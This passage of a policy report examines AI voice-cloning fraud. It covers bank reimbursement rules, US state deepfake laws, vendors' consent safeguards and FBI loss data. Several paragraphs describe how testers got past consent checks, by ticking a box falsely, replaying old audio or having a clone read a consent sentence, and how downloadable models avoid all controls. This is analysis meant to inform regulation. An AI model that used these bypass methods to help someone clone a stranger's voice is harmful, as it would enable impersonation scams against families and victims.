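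The survey is good evidence that platforms respond slowly, but weaker evidence about the growth of fraud, because a bank that looks harder will identify more scams. It covers criminals who pose as banks, with or without AI, but not those who pose as relatives.

Consumer groups want banks to bear these losses. Consumer Reports' *Stronger consumer protections needed for peer-to peer payment app fraud victims* argues that generative AI can produce scams that even well-informed customers struggle to detect, and that banks are in the best position to prevent and absorb the losses. The National Consumer Law Center's *Strategies to Prevent Payment Fraud* (2025) calls for changing the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 to protect customers who are tricked into making a transfer.

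In *Statement for the Record* (2026), written for the Consumer Federation of America, Rust argues that banks improve their systems when regulators press them. Zelle introduced new fraud tools in the summer of 2023, while the CFPB was examining the network. In December 2024 the agency sued Zelle's operator and three large banks over an estimated $870 million in customer losses, and in March 2025, under new leadership, it dropped the case permanently. The timing fits Rust's argument but does not prove it. The sharp falls at the worst-affected British firms are somewhat better evidence.

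A distress call made with a cloned voice is one of the stronger cases for making banks cover the loss. The telephone company may see only an ordinary call from a valid number. The victim's bank can see a customer sending $15,000 to someone she has never paid before, and the receiving bank can see a new account where money arrives and leaves within hours. But bank staff cannot always stop a determined customer, and Benda notes that criminals coach victims to lie about why they are sending money.

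Banks also warn that small banks might struggle to cover the losses, and that banks might raise fees or become stricter about who can open an account, according to Banking Exchange's *Banking Associations Criticize New Legislation for Financial Scams*. In Britain, most firms absorbed the cost in the short term, and because fraud fell, their total spending on refunds did not rise. But the burden was heavier for some firms, and the United States has thousands of small banks, so its results may differ.

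Another objection is that customers will become careless, or invent scams, if they expect a refund. An executive at Wells Fargo told senators that refunding authorised payments would encourage customers to game the system. So far there is little sign of this in Britain, where firms refused only 0.5% of claims, by value, because the customer had invented the fraud.

That evidence is less reassuring than it looks. Some British firms told Frontier Economics that they suspected more false claims than they could prove, and that the standard of care was hard to enforce. Only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, so most could hardly have become careless because they expected a refund. But the objection is weak for distress scams anyway, because a mother who thinks her son is in jail is unlikely to be considering whether her bank will repay her.

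British banks make the same complaint as American ones, even though they refund victims. "Only the banking sector reimburses victims, but this is not stopping fraud," said Ruth Ray of UK Finance. Her organisation found that 66% of authorised payment fraud cases start online and 17% over telecommunications networks (UK Finance, 2026). These figures are a good argument for charging online and telecoms companies a share of the losses, but they do not justify leaving the loss with the victim. A bank could refund the customer first and then recover part of the money from those companies, as it now does from the receiving bank.

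Two senators introduced the *Protecting Consumers From Payment Scams Act* (U.S. Senate, 2024) in August 2024. It would have treated payments made through deception like unauthorized ones, with the two banks involved splitting the cost evenly, as in Britain. Four banking associations opposed the bill (ABA Banking Journal, 2024), and Congress did not pass it.

In June 2026 Representative Maxine Waters proposed a similar change for members of the uniformed services only, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Her amendment would also remove the exclusion for bank wires, so if the woman in Ohio were in the army, it would cover her $15,000 whether she used the app or went to a branch.

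### Did general repayment rules help sooner than rules about AI?

In Britain, the consumer group Which? formally complained in 2016 about scams that persuade people to pay. Banks and consumer groups agreed a voluntary repayment code in May 2019, two months after the call to the British energy firm. Frontier Economics reports that the code covered around 90% of relevant payments by 2022. In 2023, the year that cheap cloning arrived, banks that had signed the code repaid 68% of their customers' losses to these scams. Other banks repaid 17%, not counting TSB, which had its own refund guarantee.

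British victims of cloned voices already had a fair chance of a refund when the FCC ruled on AI voices in February 2024. Neither that ruling nor the FTC's impersonation rule requires a bank to return any money.

Like the American wire fraud law, the British rules do not require proof that a voice was artificial, so a victim gets the same refund whether the scammer used a cloned voice or their own.

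A technology-neutral rule helps only if it covers the right losses. Regulation E is decades older than the British code and, like it, does not mention AI, yet it leaves most victims of distress calls without a refund. Britain's mandatory refunds began eight years after Which? made its complaint, but they reached victims of cloned voices early because work on the rules had begun before the technology was cheap.

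## Which laws were passed, and whom do they protect?

American states have passed more than 200 laws on deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of real people's faces or voices, but only a handful mainly protect people who lose money to a cloned voice. Legislators first addressed fake sexual images and election deepfakes, then the imitation of singers. The first state criminal laws aimed at deepfake fraud took effect in 2025. This order is partly sensible, because fraud was already a crime everywhere, while older laws did not cover some of the other harms.

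### What the legislative trackers count

States passed their first laws on pornographic deepfakes in 2019, the year of the theft from the British energy firm. Around the start of April 2024, MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 14 states with laws on sexual deepfakes made without consent and 10 with limits on deepfakes in political campaigns. Tennessee had just become the first state to pass a deepfake law on any other subject, in its case to protect musicians. By this count, a year after cheap cloning arrived, no state had a deepfake law written for fraud victims.

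The totals then grew quickly. By July 30, 2026, 48 states had laws on pornographic deepfakes and 33 had laws on political ones, according to figures from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics (Ryan, 2026, *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*). Ballotpedia also found that 87% of deepfake laws dated from 2024 or later.

Fraud has remained a small category of state deepfake law. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counts 64 new state laws between January and July 10, 2025. The three most common topics were sexually explicit material (42 laws), regulation of technology companies (9) and political communications (8), so at most eight laws dealt with fraud. *Criminalizing Deepfakes* (Fichtner and Strader, 2026) found 89 laws in 41 states between January 2018 and May 2025, and put fraud in a leftover group with commercial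 impersonation.

Legislators gave the widest protection to people depicted in fake sexual images. Candidates and performers are better organised than fraud victims, but legislators clearly acted earlier only for candidates. Ten states had acted on political deepfakes before any state acted on deepfake fraud. Tennessee was the only state with a law protecting performers in the spring of 2024. In 2025 four states passed laws on "digital replicas" of people, according to MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025), but one of these, Pennsylvania's, is really a law against fraud. By the end of 2025 New Hampshire, New Jersey and Texas also had laws that covered deepfake fraud, so fraud victims had roughly caught up with performers.

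The trackers count images, video and audio together, so their totals don't show how many laws cover voices. Laws on sexual deepfakes mostly concern images and video, while a political deepfake law can easily apply to a robocall. A count of voice laws alone would probably show a larger share protecting candidates.

### Performers: Tennessee's ELVIS Act

In 2023 an AI-generated song imitating the voices of Drake and The Weeknd drew millions of listens before studios forced online platforms to remove it. Tennessee, the centre of the country music business, had protected people's names and likenesses from commercial use for decades, but not their voices, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) explains. Governor Bill Lee signed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act on March 21, 2024, after both chambers passed it unanimously. The Tennessee Governor's Office's signing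 announcement, *PHOTOS* (2024), presents the act as protection for songwriters, performers and other music professionals.

The text is broader than that. Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024) gives "every individual" a property right in their voice, famous or not, and defines a voice to include a simulation of it. Since July 1, 2024, a person has been open to a lawsuit for any of the following:

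- knowingly using someone's voice without consent to advertise, raise funds or solicit purchases
- making someone's voice available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorise it
- distributing a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person did not authorise this

The person imitated can sue, and so can a record company that has the person under an exclusive contract. The remedies come mostly from the 1984 law that the Act amended. A court can order the infringer to stop, pay for the person's losses and hand over the profits. The Act exempts news, criticism, satire and parody to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

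If Deborah Del Mastro and her daughter had lived in Tennessee when the caller played what sounded like the daughter crying, the daughter might have had a claim under the Act, because the caller used her voice to get money. However, a ransom demand is an odd fit for a clause about advertising and fundraising, and the clause on making a voice available to the public would be harder to apply to a call to one person. Del Mastro, who lost the $5,400, would have had no claim, because nobody had copied her voice.

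The clause on tools is unusual, because the FTC abandoned its attempt to cover suppliers. The clause clearly covers an app sold as a generator of one star's voice. It probably does not cover a general service that clones whatever recording the user uploads, since that service's main function is not to produce any one person's voice. A plaintiff could still argue that each voice the service clones belongs to a "particular" person.

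The estates of famous singers have brought the best-known cases so far. In November 2025, Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola over an advertising campaign, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash's Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025). The estate alleges that an agency hired a Cash tribute singer to imitate him as closely as possible. The case isn't about AI, but the ELVIS Act can still apply because its definition of a simulated voice does not mention AI. On November 6, 2026, Elvis Presley Enterprises sued Suno, an AI music generator, under the Act in a California court, according to *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (So, 2026). The suit also alleges copyright infringement, according to *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026).

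### Candidates: California's election law

California's AB 2839 took effect on September 17, 2024, the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. It banned knowingly and maliciously distributing election communications with materially deceptive content in the 120 days before an election, and in some cases for 60 days after it. Candidates, election officials and people who received the material could sue for damages or a court order. A companion law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to block or label such content.

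Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical political videos, sued on the day of the signing. On October 2, after the law had been in force for 15 days, Judge John Mendez blocked all of AB 2839 except one part about audio. He called most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he ruled that Section 230, the liability shield for online services, overrode AB 2655 for the two platforms that had sued, X and Rumble. Later that month he permanently blocked AB 2839 as a violation of the First Amendment. The state appealed in September, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*.

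Ryan reports that, as of July 2026, all but four of the states that regulate political deepfakes let people publish them with a disclosure. This option makes those states' laws easier to defend in court, though someone like Steve Kramer, who arranged the fake Biden call, would have ignored a disclosure rule.

Laws against deepfake fraud face much less constitutional risk than laws against political deepfakes. American courts strongly protect political speech, including satire and many false statements, but the First Amendment has never protected lies told to take someone's money. Legislators worried about free speech could have started with fraud, but older laws already covered it.

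### Crimes of deceptive impersonation

New Hampshire was among the first states with a crime that covers deepfake fraud. Its law took effect on January 1, 2025. MultiState's *States Rush to Criminalize AI-Powered Fraud* (2025) summarizes it as making it a felony to create or present a deepfake of an identifiable person with intent to embarrass, harass, defame or extort that person, or to cause them other financial or reputational harm. When a distress scam caller imitates a daughter to rob her mother, this wording fits the daughter's injury better than the mother's, because it refers to intent to harm the person imitated.

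The New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 40* of April 2, 2025, makes it a crime to create, request or use deceptive audio or video to commit any other crime, including theft and fraud. Anyone who loses property as a result counts as a victim and can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, with possible punitive damages and lawyers' fees, even if the offender hasn't been convicted. Judges must make offenders serve the sentences for the deepfake and the fraud one after the other. Fortune's *Creating and sharing deepfakes through tools such as OpenAI* (2025) reports that the maximum prison term under the law is five years.

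The New Jersey law protects fraud victims because legislators chose to cover every underlying crime, but fraud was not the main reason for it. A high school student who had been the target of sexual deepfakes supported the bill, MultiState reports, and the legislature's opening findings give sexual abuse, false political advertising and harassment as examples of misuse.

Pennsylvania's law targeted the distress scam from the start. Its sponsor, Senator Tracy Pennycuick, spoke of "criminals impersonating loved ones to swindle the elderly" in Pennsylvania Senate Republicans' *Pennycuick Bill Targeting Rise of Deepfake Scams Signed into Law* (2025). The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Act 35* (2025) makes it an offence, called digital forgery, to create a fake likeness of a real person and distribute it as genuine "with intent to defraud or injure anyone". The fake must closely resemble the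 real person, misrepresent what they said or did, be likely to deceive a reasonable listener, and lack the person's consent. The offence is normally a misdemeanor but becomes a felony when it is part of a scheme to defraud, coerce or steal.

That felony adds less than it seems to, because theft of more than $2,000 was already a felony of the same degree in Pennsylvania. The new offence matters more when the sum is small, and prosecutors can use it even if nobody pays. It may not cover a criminal who speaks through software that changes his voice during the call, because the law's definition of a fake voice refers to an "audio recording". The FCC's ruling on AI voices is open to a similar dispute.

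Texas went furthest in protecting victims. Its *S.B. No. 2373*, in force since September 1, 2025, covers images, audio or text made or altered with AI "or other computer software" to deceive people for financial exploitation. It also covers phishing. The fake does not have to copy a real person, so the law can apply to an invented lawyer with an AI voice as well as to a cloned grandson. Victims can recover their losses, compensation for mental anguish, the criminal's profits and legal fees. The state attorney general can separately seek up to $1,000 for each day the fake circulates.

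The penalty for the Texas crime increases with the amount stolen, and for most amounts it is one grade higher than for ordinary theft. If a Texan lost $5,400, as Del Mastro did, the maximum sentence would be ten years, compared with two for ordinary theft.

The law also lets "the person who is the subject of the action" use a pseudonym in civil cases. Legislators presumably meant to help embarrassed victims come forward, but the phrase could equally describe the defendant.

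The next table shows how the three 2025 laws would apply to the $15,000 distress call from the previous section if prosecutors could prove that the caller used a cloned voice.

| | In force since | Who can bring a case | Maximum prison term for the new offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | April 2, 2025 | Prosecutors and the person who paid | 5 years, on top of the term for the fraud |
| Texas | September 1, 2025 | Prosecutors, the attorney general and the person who paid | 10 years |
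| Pennsylvania | September 5, 2025 | Prosecutors | 7 years |

The newer crimes generally require proof that the voice was artificial, while wire fraud does not. New Jersey's definition excludes fakes that rely on a person's ability to mimic someone else, so an accomplice who imitates a voice without AI commits only the older crimes.

The right to sue is of little use against a thief nobody can find, and these laws mostly leave alone the companies that sell voice clones. Pennsylvania exempts the developers of any technology used to make a fake. Texas does not name AI developers, but it punishes only people who knowingly spread fakes or use them to take money. New Jersey's exemption is less secure because it protects AI developers only where Section 230 does not treat them as the speaker or source of the content, and it is unsettled whether a company is the source of speech that its own system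 generates.

Other states were slower. Virginia's governor signed a law in March 2025 that would make it a misdemeanor to use synthetic content in a fraud, but it could take effect only if the legislature passed it again in 2026. By that spring, twelve more states had introduced bills on fraudulent deepfakes, according to MultiState.

### Duties to disclose an AI voice

Some laws require people to disclose that they are using AI, even when no one intends harm. Since May 7, 2025, Utah has required sellers who contact consumers using generative AI to say so if a consumer asks. Utah had already established that using AI is no defence to a breach of its consumer protection laws.

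The duty to disclose AI use helps against a pushy telemarketer with a business address, but it won't protect a grandmother who asks a caller posing as her grandson whether he is a machine, because the criminal will deny it.

Much earlier, China had imposed duties on the companies that provide the technology. Its Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services took effect on January 10, 2023, the same month that Microsoft researchers presented a system that could clone a voice from a three-second recording. Providers must verify their users' real identities. If a tool edits faces or voices, its provider must prompt users to inform the person whose face or voice is being edited and get that person's separate consent. Providers must also put a conspicuous label on imitated voices that could mislead the public. Further rules in September 2025 specified how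 to label audio, for instance with a spoken notice at the beginning or end.

The consent duty is weak against fraud, because the provider only has to prompt the user, and a thief can ignore the prompt. Labels are a little better, since the company adds them and a thief would have to remove them. But cutting a spoken notice from an audio file takes seconds, and a criminal can use open-source software that never adds one. The identity check is probably the most useful of the three, because it gives police a name to investigate after the crime.

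The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide systems for generating audio to mark the output in a form that software can detect. It also requires those who use AI to create a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. Companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaching either duty. The Act set August 2, 2026, as the start date for both, more than three and a half years after China's rules began. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving existing systems more time to meet the marking duty. A hidden mark could help a bank or telephone company spot a clone, but only if the mark survives a phone line and the criminal used a system that adds it.

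It would be hard to show that any of these laws reduced fraud. China's rules have been in force the longest, and they did not stop such fraud entirely. In April 2023, three months after they took effect, a businessman in Fuzhou sent 4.3 million yuan (about $600,000) to a criminal who imitated a friend's face and voice on a video call. One case cannot show whether such frauds would have been more common without the rules. Researchers would need to know how many frauds involved cloned voices before and after, and victims and police often cannot tell. The British refund rule was easier to evaluate because banks record every claim, whatever method the criminal used.

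The oldest American law on AI voice cloning fraud, New Hampshire's, has been in force for less than two years, and a police investigation into one well-organised group can take longer.

### What Congress considered

The federal Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. It does not cover the use of cloned voices for fraud, so federal priorities resemble those of the states.

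The best-known federal proposal on voices is the NO FAKES Act. It would give people control over digital replicas of their voice and likeness, let them demand that platforms remove unauthorised copies, and allow them to sue, with exceptions for news and parody. Biometric Update reports that entertainment and music groups and YouTube support it, while civil liberties groups warn that it could discourage lawful parody and remixes. Like the ELVIS Act, it would mainly help the person imitated. Its removal provisions would matter a great deal to singers but would not help against scam phone calls, which leave nothing online to remove.

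The Act would protect everyone on paper, but celebrities are likely to have more resources to get fakes removed, according to Sharma and colleagues, who compared American bills and laws by their effect on different groups. They found the patchwork of rules least adequate for people without much money or legal help. Many victims of distress scams are in that position.

Two bills deal more directly with fraud. The QUIET Act, which House members introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would require robocallers to disclose AI that imitates a human, and would double the penalties for using it to impersonate someone with intent to defraud. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act of November 2025 would raise the maximum penalties for fraud committed with AI. Neither these bills nor the NO FAKES Act appears to have become law. This probably makes little difference to victims, since the wire fraud law already allows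 long sentences and heavier fines have little effect on offenders who do not pay them.

### Federal pressure on state AI laws

A 2025 House budget bill would also have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on July 1. During the debate, senators proposed an amendment, later withdrawn, to exempt general laws on deceptive practices and on a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness". The ELVIS Act would probably have survived under that version. The new criminal laws on deepfakes were less certain to, because they single out synthetic media and are not obviously general laws.

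President Trump returned to the idea in December 2025 with an executive order. It created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws that are not "minimally burdensome", and told the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with onerous ones. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counts 109 new state AI laws by July 1, 2026, down from 121 by the same date a year earlier. The number of states passing them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, though some legislatures were still in session. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have steered states towards subjects the order exempts, such as child safety.

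An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a court to block it. The fraud laws are poor targets because they punish thieves and require almost nothing of AI companies. Challenging them would also be awkward for an administration that has announced its own crackdown on scams. The ELVIS Act's clause on toolmakers is more vulnerable, because it can make a technology company liable for what its product does. Federal pressure may matter most for laws states have not yet written, especially any that would require cloning companies to check their customers or obtain proof of consent.

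## What did the companies that sell voice cloning do?

The companies that sell voice cloning responded to its misuse faster than any American agency, but their limits have done little to stop determined impostors. ElevenLabs restricted its tool nine days after opening it to the public in January 2023, and OpenAI withheld a similar tool from general release. But in 2025, four of six popular products cloned a voice for anyone who ticked a box. Criminals can also download cloning software that no company supervises.

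### Two opposite launches

ElevenLabs released a trial version of its speech tool on January 23, 2023, according to Benzinga's *AI voice simulator misused to deepfake Emma Watson, Joe Rogan, Justin Roiland*. Users could clone a voice by uploading samples of it. Within a week, Vice found, members of the forum 4chan appeared to have used the tool to make the voices of celebrities such as Joe Rogan and Emma Watson say racist things. AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) reported that ElevenLabs said it had been a "crazy weekend" and admitted to a growing number of misuse cases.

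The company asked the public to comment on three ideas, according to International Business Times: requiring payment details or identity documents, having users read out a set text to show that the voice was theirs, or closing the self-service tool and checking every request by hand. It started with the mildest option. By February 1 it had announced that it would stop free users from creating custom voices, release a detection tool, and ban accounts reported for harmful content, according to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023).

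Charging for clones deters pranksters and leaves a payment record. But Recorded Future (2023), a security company, found that paid cloning services rarely cost more than $5 a month, which is too little to deter a thief who hopes to steal thousands. A year after the new limits, an acquaintance of Steve Kramer used ElevenLabs to make the fake Biden message. ElevenLabs banned the account and changed its impersonation policy in February 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking*.

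OpenAI first developed its own cloning model, Voice Engine, in late 2022, before ElevenLabs opened its trial. It used the model for ChatGPT's spoken replies and for six preset voices built from recordings of professional actors. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), published on March 29, announced that Voice Engine could copy a speaker from 15 seconds of audio and that the company would not release it widely. A few partners could use it if the original speaker gave explicit consent and listeners knew the voice was artificial. One group of doctors used it with a video from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour.

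OpenAI has since relaxed this position somewhat. As of October 2026, it offers cloning from a recording only to "eligible customers", who must apply through its sales team and can create at most 20 such voices per organisation. Any developer can generate a new voice from a written description, although OpenAI's rules forbid asking for an imitation of a named person. A voice generated this way would not help a fraudster impersonate a victim's daughter, but it would suit a character like the fake lawyers in the $129 million case, whom the victims had never heard speak.

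OpenAI's caution kept one good tool away from criminals but didn't make cloning much harder to get, because ElevenLabs and others were selling it throughout. ElevenLabs has kept selling its tool to the public. By October 2026 it was advertising its fourth-generation speech model alongside its *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026), which acknowledges that criminals could use voice AI to deceive voters.

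### Consumer Reports' test of six products

In March 2025 the American nonprofit Consumer Reports published the best-known test of these safeguards. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio with six products, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). This is roughly what a scammer would do with a clip from TikTok. They also sent the companies questions about their practices.

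NBC Miami reports how each product fared and what a custom voice cost:

| Product | What it required as proof of consent | How the check could fail | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A ticked box | The user lies | $5 |
| Speechify | A ticked box | The user lies | Free |
| PlayHT | A ticked box | The user lies | Free |
| Lovo | A ticked box | The user lies | Free |
| Resemble AI | Audio recorded in real time | The user plays an old recording into the microphone | $1 |
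| Descript | A recorded statement of consent | The user makes the statement with another company's clone | Free |

The box is more a legal safeguard than a practical one. It lets the company say that the user broke its terms, and it may make an honest user stop and think, but someone planning to steal money will be willing to lie. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript also opened accounts for anyone who gave a name and an email address, according to Claburn, a reporter for The Register, so there was little to identify a user who had lied.

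The researchers got past Resemble AI's check by playing a recording from a computer, because the software could not tell live speech from old audio played through a loudspeaker. The company told NBC News that it had "robust safeguards" against impersonation. Descript did best because few people have ever been recorded reading its consent statement. But a user could first clone the voice with one of the other services and have the clone read the statement, so Descript's check depends partly on how well its competitors' checks work.

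Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the test's sample was small, that some of the information came from the companies themselves, and that not all of them answered. The six products tested are also only part of the market. These limits matter less than they would in a survey of how often fraud happens, because one successful clone is enough to show that a product lets strangers copy a voice.

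According to Biometric Update's *'Hi mom, it's me'*, ElevenLabs responded by listing other protections: customer screening, a voice check, a blocked list and signed data attached to its audio files. There is little public sign that the test changed how the four weakest products handle consent. On its current safety page, ElevenLabs promises "technological verification" for its professional cloning tool, which makes the closest copies, but mentions no such check for quicker clones.

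### What a stronger consent check can do

*Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner et al., 2026) describes a Turkish speech system from the company PatientDesk AI, released in October 2026. The system offers two kinds of voice clone. An instant clone copies a voice from 3 to 30 seconds of audio. A professional clone sounds closer to the original but needs one to five minutes of speech and about two minutes of extra training.

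For a professional clone, the voice's owner has to be present:

1. The website shows a random Turkish sentence, one of about three million, which expires after 15 minutes.
2. The speaker reads it aloud in the browser.
3. Speech recognition software confirms that the words are right.
4. A second program compares the reading with the uploaded recordings and accepts it if the similarity score is at least 0.45.

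The random sentence prevents the trick that worked against Resemble AI, because no old recording will contain it. In tests with 13 speakers, the voice comparison wrongly rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and wrongly accepted 0.45% of pairs of different people. These rates are rough because there were so few speakers, and they apply only to impostors who use their own voices.

A clone is much harder to keep out. Saygili and colleagues found that instant clones made from 20 to 30 seconds of audio scored between 0.64 and 0.67 for similarity to real recordings of the same person. If the consent check measures similarity in the same way, these clones would comfortably pass it. PatientDesk foresaw part of this problem, and its service refuses to speak any consent sentence that is still waiting to be read aloud. But the company cannot stop someone from typing the sentence into a rival's software,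 and 15 minutes is plenty of time to do it.

OpenAI's current check has the same weakness in a simpler form. The speaker must read a fixed consent sentence that OpenAI publishes, and the voice must match the sample. A thief could prepare a cloned reading days in advance. OpenAI's main protection is probably its sales team, since a criminal would have to pass as a business customer before uploading anything.

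Instant clones from PatientDesk have no such protection. Users state that they have the speaker's consent, and the company keeps a record of the statement. Saygili and colleagues write that "only the user's statement of consent stands in the way of misuse", and they plan to add live verification. A distress scammer would want the instant clone, because it needs only a short clip and the caller needs only a few seconds of crying. ElevenLabs makes a similar distinction. According to an earlier version of its safety page, its voice check ensures that users of the "high-fidelity" tool can clone only their own voices.

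Companies have a commercial reason to protect the better product first, since a live check takes up honest customers' time and casual users may leave. This is the wrong order for preventing fraud, because a frightened parent on the phone is unlikely to notice the difference in quality.

### Blocked voices

Some companies refuse to clone the voices of certain politicians and celebrities. Their software compares each upload with stored voiceprints of these people and rejects close matches. ElevenLabs' list covers hundreds of public figures. PatientDesk has no specific policy on public figures beyond asking for consent, as it does for everyone.

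In May 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British-American nonprofit, tried to clone the voices of eight politicians, including Biden, with six popular tools. It concluded that the tools were "wide-open to abuse in elections", Michigan Public (2024) reports. Companies can improve blocking with better software and longer lists of protected voices. But even a complete list of famous people would not have helped Deborah Del Mastro, whose daughter is not famous, and it would rarely include the head of a medium-sized company.

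Lists also become less accurate as they grow, because more of the people on them will sound like an innocent customer. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, studied the related problem of identifying which of 1,168 Japanese voice actors a clone had copied. A general system trained on English speech wrongly matched about half the clones of people outside the group to an actor in it. At the same setting, the system missed 32% of the clones that one popular program had made of the actors.

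Voice actors are especially hard to tell apart because their trained voices are alike and each performs many characters. A system trained on such actors cut the false matches to between 1.5% and 10%. An upload is a real recording, not a clone, so a list of blocked voices should miss fewer of its targets than Kato's system did. But the false matches suggest that a list of everyone who might be impersonated would be unworkable.

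### Marks, detectors and account records

The remaining safeguards work after someone has made the clone. One is a watermark, a pattern in the sound that people cannot hear but the company's software can detect. OpenAI put one in Voice Engine's output so that it could trace any recording to its source. Another is signed metadata, a tamper-evident note attached to the audio file that records where it came from. ElevenLabs uses a shared industry standard for this, so other companies can read the note.

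Metadata is useful when a news site receives a suspicious file, but it is lost when someone plays the file over the phone, because the call carries only sound. PatientDesk's label is lost too, because its service sends the label alongside the audio. A watermark is part of the sound and might survive the call, but compression and background noise can damage it, and the victim's phone would need software that looks for that particular company's watermark.

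ElevenLabs also offers a standalone detector that estimates whether a clip came from its own tools, so a negative result does not rule out a clone made elsewhere. Its partnership with Reality Defender, which sells detection software, is more promising. ElevenLabs supplied more than 295 hours of artificial speech, about a fifth of the material on which Reality Defender trains its software. This matters because, as Kato notes, detectors tend to do badly on speech from systems that were not in their training data.

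Finally, a company can keep records of which user made each clip. ElevenLabs said in its first week of trouble that it could trace any audio it had generated back to the user, and ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* explains that everyone who uses its cloning tools must give contact and payment details. Tracing often fails in fraud cases because it requires a recording of the clone, which victims of a sudden phone call rarely have, and an account that leads to a real person, which an account opened with a stolen card does not. It works best against an amateur who pays with his own card and whose message reaches thousands of answering machines.

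### Cloning software that anyone can download

All of these safeguards depend on the user having to go through a company. Many developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone can then copy them and run the model on a private computer. There is no account to ban, no box to tick and no record of what the user typed. If the program adds a watermark, a competent user can often remove that step. The developer cannot recall the copies after learning of a crime.

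Downloadable voice-cloning software is good enough to use. Kato made the clones in the study with freely available systems that copy a voice from a sample without further training. PatientDesk based its product on the design of VoxCPM2, a downloadable model that speaks 30 languages, and used VoxCPM2 to produce 90% of the product's training audio. A version of VoxCPM2 that PatientDesk had trained further scored higher for similarity than PatientDesk's own model (0.64 against 0.41) when cloning a voice from an English recording into Turkish.

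PatientDesk withheld the weights of its cloning model and released a much smaller model that reads Turkish clearly in a single invented voice and cannot clone anyone's voice. This is a sensible compromise for researchers who want to share their work, since many uses of artificial speech don't require copying a real person. Cloning models that others have already published remain available.

Controls by the companies that sell voice cloning can still reduce fraud, mainly by making it less convenient. Recorded Future noted in 2023 that easy online services let unskilled criminals do things they otherwise couldn't, and these criminals may give up if they have to install and run a model themselves. Commercial clones may also be more convincing, since players in Müller and Choong's listening game were worse at spotting fakes from commercial services. But a group that can steal $129 million can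 easily afford to hire someone who knows how to run free cloning software.

OpenAI says it monitors how its partners use Voice Engine, and ElevenLabs employs moderators to review flagged content. Sellers have the text of every sentence their clones speak, so they could also hold back a new account that uploads a stranger's voice and types a plea for bail money. This would catch the most obvious scam scripts, but a line like "Mom, I'm so sorry" could equally come from a radio play.

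### Legal pressure on the sellers

Consumer Reports argued that some companies were probably already breaking consumer protection law. After its test, it petitioned the FTC to investigate companies that make voice cloning scams easier and to resume work on the agency's rule against impersonating individuals (*More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*). It also asked state attorneys general to use their own powers. The FTC had already shelved its proposal on suppliers, and it does not appear to have acted against a seller of voice clones. No state appears to have won a penalty from such a seller over fraud.

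Private lawsuits have mostly made a different complaint, that companies trained their systems on people's voices without permission. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Google and Meta were asking federal judges to dismiss claims by book narrators and others. Later that month, The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026) reported claims against nine companies over users' recordings. If these plaintiffs win, companies may have to pay for voices or get consent before training, but a customer could still upload a stranger's voice to the finished product.

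One example suggests that a clear legal risk changes what companies sell. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lets American customers upload a voice sample and use the resulting voice immediately, except in Illinois. xAI gives no reason for the exception, but the likeliest explanation is a 2008 Illinois law that lets people sue companies that collect their voiceprints without written consent.

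## How large are the losses, and have they fallen?

Nobody knows how much money criminals have taken with cloned voices. The closest official figure is from the FBI, which recorded $893 million in losses for 2025 from complaints that refer to AI. Most of that money went into fake investments, and the FBI linked only a little over $5 million to distress scams. Reported losses to fraud of all kinds have kept rising in the United States. The FBI did not count AI complaints before 2025, so its figures cannot show whether the 2024 rules reduced voice cloning fraud.

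### The FBI's first count

Victims report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026, contains the center's first separate count of complaints involving AI. These 22,364 complaints accounted for about 2.2% of all complaints received in 2025 and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Losses | Share of the $893 million |
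|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 70.7% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 3.4% |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 2.2% |
| Confidence and romance fraud, including distress scams | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.1% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 1.4% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.8% |
| Other listed types | 6,854 | $78.2 million | 8.7% |
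| Missing from the FBI's breakdown | 8,868 | $94.8 million | 10.6% |

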